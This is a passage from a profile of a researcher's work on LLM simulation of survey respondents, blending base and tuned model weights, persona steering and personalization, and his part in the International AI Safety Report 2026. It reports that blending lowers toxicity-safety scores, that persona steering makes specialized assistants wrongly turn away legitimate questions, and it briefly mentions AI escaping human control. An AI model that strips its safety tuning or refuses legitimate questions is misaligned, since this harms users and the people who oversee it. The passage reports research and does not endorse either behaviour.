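Some of the disagreement over size may come from how researchers prompt the models. Wang and colleagues collected one prediction per respondent and added them up, whereas in SimBench, tuned models give the percentages directly. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), asking for the percentages reduced the error on a large American survey from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023, where 0 is a perfect match. Simulating respondents one at a time, which is what most people mean by a synthetic survey, will therefore probably give worse results than SimBench scores suggest.

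Getting the percentages right may not be enough. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) give the example of a proposed data center. A simulated survey could predict the level of support correctly and still be wrong about who supports it, why, and what would change their minds. They ran eleven kinds of test on nine models and found that success on one kind did not guarantee success on the others. Most of the team work for Artificial Societies, a company with a commercial interest in simulated surveys, which makes their caution more persuasive.

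In their responsible-use statement, Hu and colleagues also caution against relying on simulations for anything where a mistake could cause harm. They add that even with better models, people from marginalized communities would lose a chance to shape decisions that affect them when an institution replaces participants with a model. The benchmark's results make this concern more pressing, since simulations were least accurate for some of the groups whose views an outsider is most likely to get wrong.

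### Two ways to weaken the assistant

If tuning makes models good at following requests but bad at representing disagreement, a natural idea is to undo some of it. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this by blending the base and tuned versions of the same model. A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and both versions have the same list with different values. In its simplest form, the blend is a weighted average:

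$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

At λ = 0 this is the base model, and at λ = 1 it is the tuned model. Hu and colleagues mostly used a variant that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. Neither method needs further training.

They were mainly concerned with calibration, which they measured by calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table shows their results for Gemma 3 12B. The first two columns come from MMLU-Pro, and the last comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum length.

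| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% |
| Halfway blend (λ = 0.5) | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% |
| Mostly tuned (λ = 0.9) | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% |
| Tuned | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% |

The halfway blend was more accurate than either of the models it combined and had half the tuned model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues describe such blends as superior to the tuned model, which is true for answering knowledge questions. But the halfway blend also lost much of the ability to follow instructions, which is the main reason to tune a model. At λ = 0.9, the blend kept almost all of that ability but improved calibration less.

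On SimBench, the best blend of a base model and a tuned model scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model alone and 18.2 for the tuned model alone. This supports the idea that tuning destroys useful information about disagreement, but the gain of 2.2 points over the tuned model is small.

The loss of safety is larger. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output where higher is safer, the tuned Gemma scored 86.4. Blending in just a tenth of the base model lowered the score to 58.2. Hu and colleagues reply that the base model is already public, so a blend gives bad actors nothing new. That is a fair answer about misuse, but it doesn't help a company whose customers would be talking to the blend. Hu and colleagues do recommend thorough safety tests before anyone uses one.

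The other remedy, presented in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), leaves the model's weights unchanged. Hu shares first authorship of the paper with Zheng Hui and Yijiang River Dong, a Cambridge researcher who also worked with him on two of the personalization papers below. The paper starts from the system prompt, the standing instructions that give a chatbot its role. Chatbots often adopt the role only partly. When the researchers told Qwen 2.5 14B to answer as a student who is weak at math, it still got 91 percent of grade-school problems right.

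Their method runs the model twice for each word, once with the desired prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run gives every possible next word a raw score, *z*. The difference between the two runs shows what the role adds, and the method exaggerates it:

$$z = z_{\text{role}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{role}} - z_{\text{default}})$$

Setting α to 0 changes nothing. The model's accuracy when playing a weak student fell to 31.5 percent at α = 1 and 11 percent at α = 2. Text written in the voice of someone of a given age, such as a six-year-old, also came closer to the right reading level. The side effects grow with α. At α = 2, the same model's accuracy when playing a strong student fell from 92.5 to 75.5 percent. In a test of whether specialized assistants stick to their subject, Dong and colleagues write that the models kept accepting legitimate questions, but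 their table shows Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance rate falling from 98.9 to 43.9 percent. Contrasting the role with a description of the specific unwanted behavior largely fixed this.

It is unclear how much this helps with simulating people. A real struggling student makes particular mistakes for particular reasons, but the test checked only that accuracy fell. Exaggerating a persona could also produce a caricature. The paper's five benchmarks did not include SimBench, so the paper provides no evidence that a stronger prompt improves predictions about populations.

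Other researchers have concluded that it's better to start from a base model than from an assistant. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 21.4 million human interactions, then on specific simulation tasks. Their model has only 8 billion parameters, yet it came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 tasks, more than any single frontier model.

### From groups back to individuals

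Personalization, adapting a model to one user, requires predictions about individuals, which SimBench avoids. A developer also has to check whether the adapted model suits the user. Asking the user is slow, so one shortcut is to describe the user to another LLM and have it judge. Dong, Hu and Collier examined this shortcut in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, published in 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a major language-processing conference.

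Later evidence adds to the doubts raised by his persona paper. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5, could predict 321 Japanese high school students' ratings of feedback on their biology answers. Without examples of a student's earlier ratings, the correlation between predicted and real ratings was only around 0.1 for many of the models. With six examples, it rose for every model, to 0.48 at best. A person's earlier responses seem to be more useful for prediction than a description of their personality.

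This suggests collecting better data about individuals, which is the purpose of *iNews* (2025). Hu wrote it as first author with Collier and it appeared at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna. *iNews* is a large dataset of individuals' emotional reactions to real news posts, including the pictures. Most earlier emotion datasets average people's reactions into a single label. In his announcement, Hu pointed out that averaging hides the differences between people, since a story that makes one person furious may barely affect a friend.

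In November 2024, commenting on another team's work, Hu asked whether simulations improve in a regular way as the description of a person gets more detailed. Wang and colleagues have since found that they do, with diminishing returns. In their three surveys, a fifth of the facts about a person provided about half of the useful information. More accurate predictions of individuals did not reliably give a more accurate picture of the population, and sometimes gave a worse one, because the remaining errors do not necessarily cancel out. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tests predictions from long records of what people did. Even with these records, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55, and humans with the same information did substantially better.

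Hu's other two papers on the subject are about what happens when personalization works. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), by Dong, Hu, Yinhong Liu, Ahmet Üstün and Collier, compared existing methods on existing datasets. It evaluated how well each method predicts users' preferences, but also whether it represents minorities fairly, whether it makes the model less safe, and how quickly it adapts to a new user. These goals can conflict. A method can score well on average but fail the few users with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalization.

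*Personalization up to a Point*, from EMNLP 2025, is about content moderation filters that learn what each user finds offensive. Such a filter would presumably let hate speech through for a user who doesn't mind it. Hu and his co-authors report that personalized moderation can perpetuate hate speech and harm the community it is meant to protect. They propose limits that an individual's preferences cannot override.

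## The International AI Safety Report and public statements on AI risk

While publishing on simulation and personalization, Hu also began writing for governments. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage them. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, mandated the report. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The second came out on February 3, 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

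In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects, so a government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. They summarize the evidence and its gaps but make no specific policy recommendations.

They also narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise from the most advanced capabilities. These include AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that escape human control. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Hu joined a report that no longer focused on bias, the subject of his *Nature Computational Science* paper.

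### Who does what

Bengio leads a writing team of just over 30 people. It has two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads (presumably one for each of the report's three chapters), four core writers, and a Writing Group of 24 that includes Hu. The list of contributors doesn't show which sections each person worked on.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society organizations and an Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a notice on Bengio's website, that 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one panel member. The panel advises the writing team, which has the final say. That independence matters because the industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose systems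 the report assesses. Three of Hu's earlier co-authors, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, were among the informal reviewers.

Hu first contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* through a Key Update, one of the shorter reports that Bengio's team publishes between editions. The First Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), from October 2025, covers new capabilities and what they mean for risk. It lists Hu as one of 16 people in the Writing Group.

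In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues turned to safeguards and risk management in the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Hu and six other writers from the first update are not among the 11 people in its Writing Group, but all seven returned for the February report. The most likely explanation is that Bengio's team chose writers by subject.

Hu co-wrote one section of the February report, "Current Capabilities", according to Gates Cambridge's *Scholar contributes to international AI safety report* (2026). The article also identifies him as the only University of Cambridge researcher in the Writing Group, which the affiliations in the contributor list confirm. MMLL, Cambridge's faculty of languages and linguistics, gives his title as "Section Writer". Neither the article nor MMLL names the section's other authors or identifies the passages he wrote.

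No later edition had been found by early December 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a page last revised in June 2026, still describes the November document as the second of two Key Updates.

### What "Current Capabilities" covers

The section is six pages long. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025. The main idea is that AI capabilities are "jagged", meaning a system can do well on a hard task and fail at one that looks easier. The table gives some of the examples.

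| Area | What systems could do | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal | Problems that need new insight |
| Software | Write and fix code for narrow, well-defined tasks | Only 50% success on tasks lasting just over two hours |
| Medicine | Diagnose more accurately than doctors in some simulations | Too unreliable and inconsistent for real clinics |
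| Images | Make photorealistic pictures and short videos | Counting the objects in a scene |
| Languages and cultures | Converse fluently in many languages | 79% of questions right on everyday U.S. culture, but 12% on Ethiopian culture |
| Robots | Follow a simple command such as "clean the kitchen" in a controlled setting | Oddly shaped objects and unexpected events |

Other failures occur across these areas. Systems still hallucinate, or invent facts, including citations to papers that don't exist. Adding irrelevant information to a math problem can make a model much less accurate. AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal with little supervision, lose track of long tasks and can be derailed by a pop-up advertisement. In software development, the best systems reached an 80 percent success rate only when tasks were limited to about 25 minutes.

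Bengio and colleagues present their summary of AI's abilities and limits as what "most experts agree" on. They cite no survey for this, so the claim is probably based on the shared judgment of the writers and reviewers.

Much of the evidence consists of benchmark scores. Leading models scored over 90 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and over 80 percent on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Such scores make it easy to compare models, but if a model saw the questions during training, a high score partly reflects memory. Most developers don't track or disclose whether this happened. Developers also reported some of the scores themselves, including the MMLU figure, which comes from an OpenAI announcement.

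The First Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, reported that the best models solved over 60 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. One analysis found that up to 35 percent of the text overlapped word for word with the benchmark, compared with 18 percent on similar tests. This suggests the models had memorized some of the benchmark, so the score probably overstates their skill at new problems.

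Memorization is only part of what the report calls the "evaluation gap", the difference between how systems perform in tests and how useful they are in practice. In one study, an agent wrote working code, but people had to do significant work on its documentation, formatting and quality before it could be used in a real project. Another found that a model's accuracy on its own didn't reliably predict how well a person would do with its help.

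Studies of people at work give mixed results. In some, programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20 to 30 percent faster. In a 2025 study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 percent on complex tasks, although the programmers believed they were working faster. Both results could be right, since the tasks and the programmers differed. But the METR study is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them.

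The section barely touches on Hu's field. Bengio and colleagues mention in one sentence that social scientists use AI to label data and to simulate how individuals and groups behave. They don't discuss how accurate the simulations are, although Hu and his co-authors had posted SimBench in October 2025, before the cutoff. The section cites none of Hu's papers, and neither does the section on influence and manipulation, although it cites the experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and others on GPT-4's persuasiveness in debates. These omissions aren't very surprising, given that there are six pages for everything AI can do and bias is outside the report's focus.

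### A snapshot from late 2025

Bengio and colleagues call reviews like theirs "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". Their examples of language systems include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but OpenAI and Anthropic soon had newer models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, an AI safety newsletter, that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 after a preview limited to "trusted partners" at the U.S. government's request. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. The table above therefore describes systems as of late 2025 and doesn't show what newer ones can or can't do.

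The two-hour figure for software is a time horizon, METR's term for the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Elsewhere in the report, Bengio and colleagues say that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. The First Key Update reported faster growth, with the best time horizon rising from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, which works out to a doubling every four to five months. If growth continued for another year, two hours would become about six and a half at the slower rate and about thirteen at the faster one. Longer time horizons may not mean equal gains in ordinary work, though, because the test tasks leave out "messy" features such as incomplete information and limited resources.

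Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at the same rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. They also report that experts disagree about whether the gains in mathematics and programming will carry over to other subjects, such as law.

Newer tests may give a better idea of how useful the systems are in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite several that use economically valuable tasks or real remote work, including the Remote Labor Index.

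### Hu's own statements

Bengio and colleagues state that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual writer. For example, its conclusion that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control is not evidence of what Hu thinks about that risk.

Hu's comments on AI risk outside his papers are short posts on the social network Bluesky. On October 16, 2025, he shared the First Key Update, said he was proud to have contributed to it, and called it a "rigorous, evidence-based look at the latest AI developments" and a "must-read". He didn't single out any particular risk in the post.

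Two weeks later, announcing his paper on blending base and tuned models, he wrote that instruction tuning makes LLMs "dangerously overconfident". This is the strongest language in his posts, and it is about reliability. Bengio and colleagues raise the related concern that people may trust wrong answers because a model states them fluently and confidently, which can have grave consequences in medicine or finance. Hu's paper supports "overconfident" better than "dangerously", since he and his co-authors did not study harm to users.

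The next day he introduced the paper on content moderation by writing, "Personalization certainly needs boundaries". The fuller argument is in the post he was sharing. Neither post specifies whether a company, a government or someone else should set the boundaries.

Hu has no known public statements on catastrophic risk from AI, how soon AI might match or surpass people, or how governments should regulate it. A third-party collection of his Bluesky posts from December 2023 to October 2025 contains none. The Gates Cambridge article about Hu's contribution quotes Bengio, not Hu. He may have discussed these subjects in talks or later posts. The closest his published work comes to a policy position is probably SimBench's responsible-use statement, written with five co-authors, which warns against letting simulations replace the people a decision affects.
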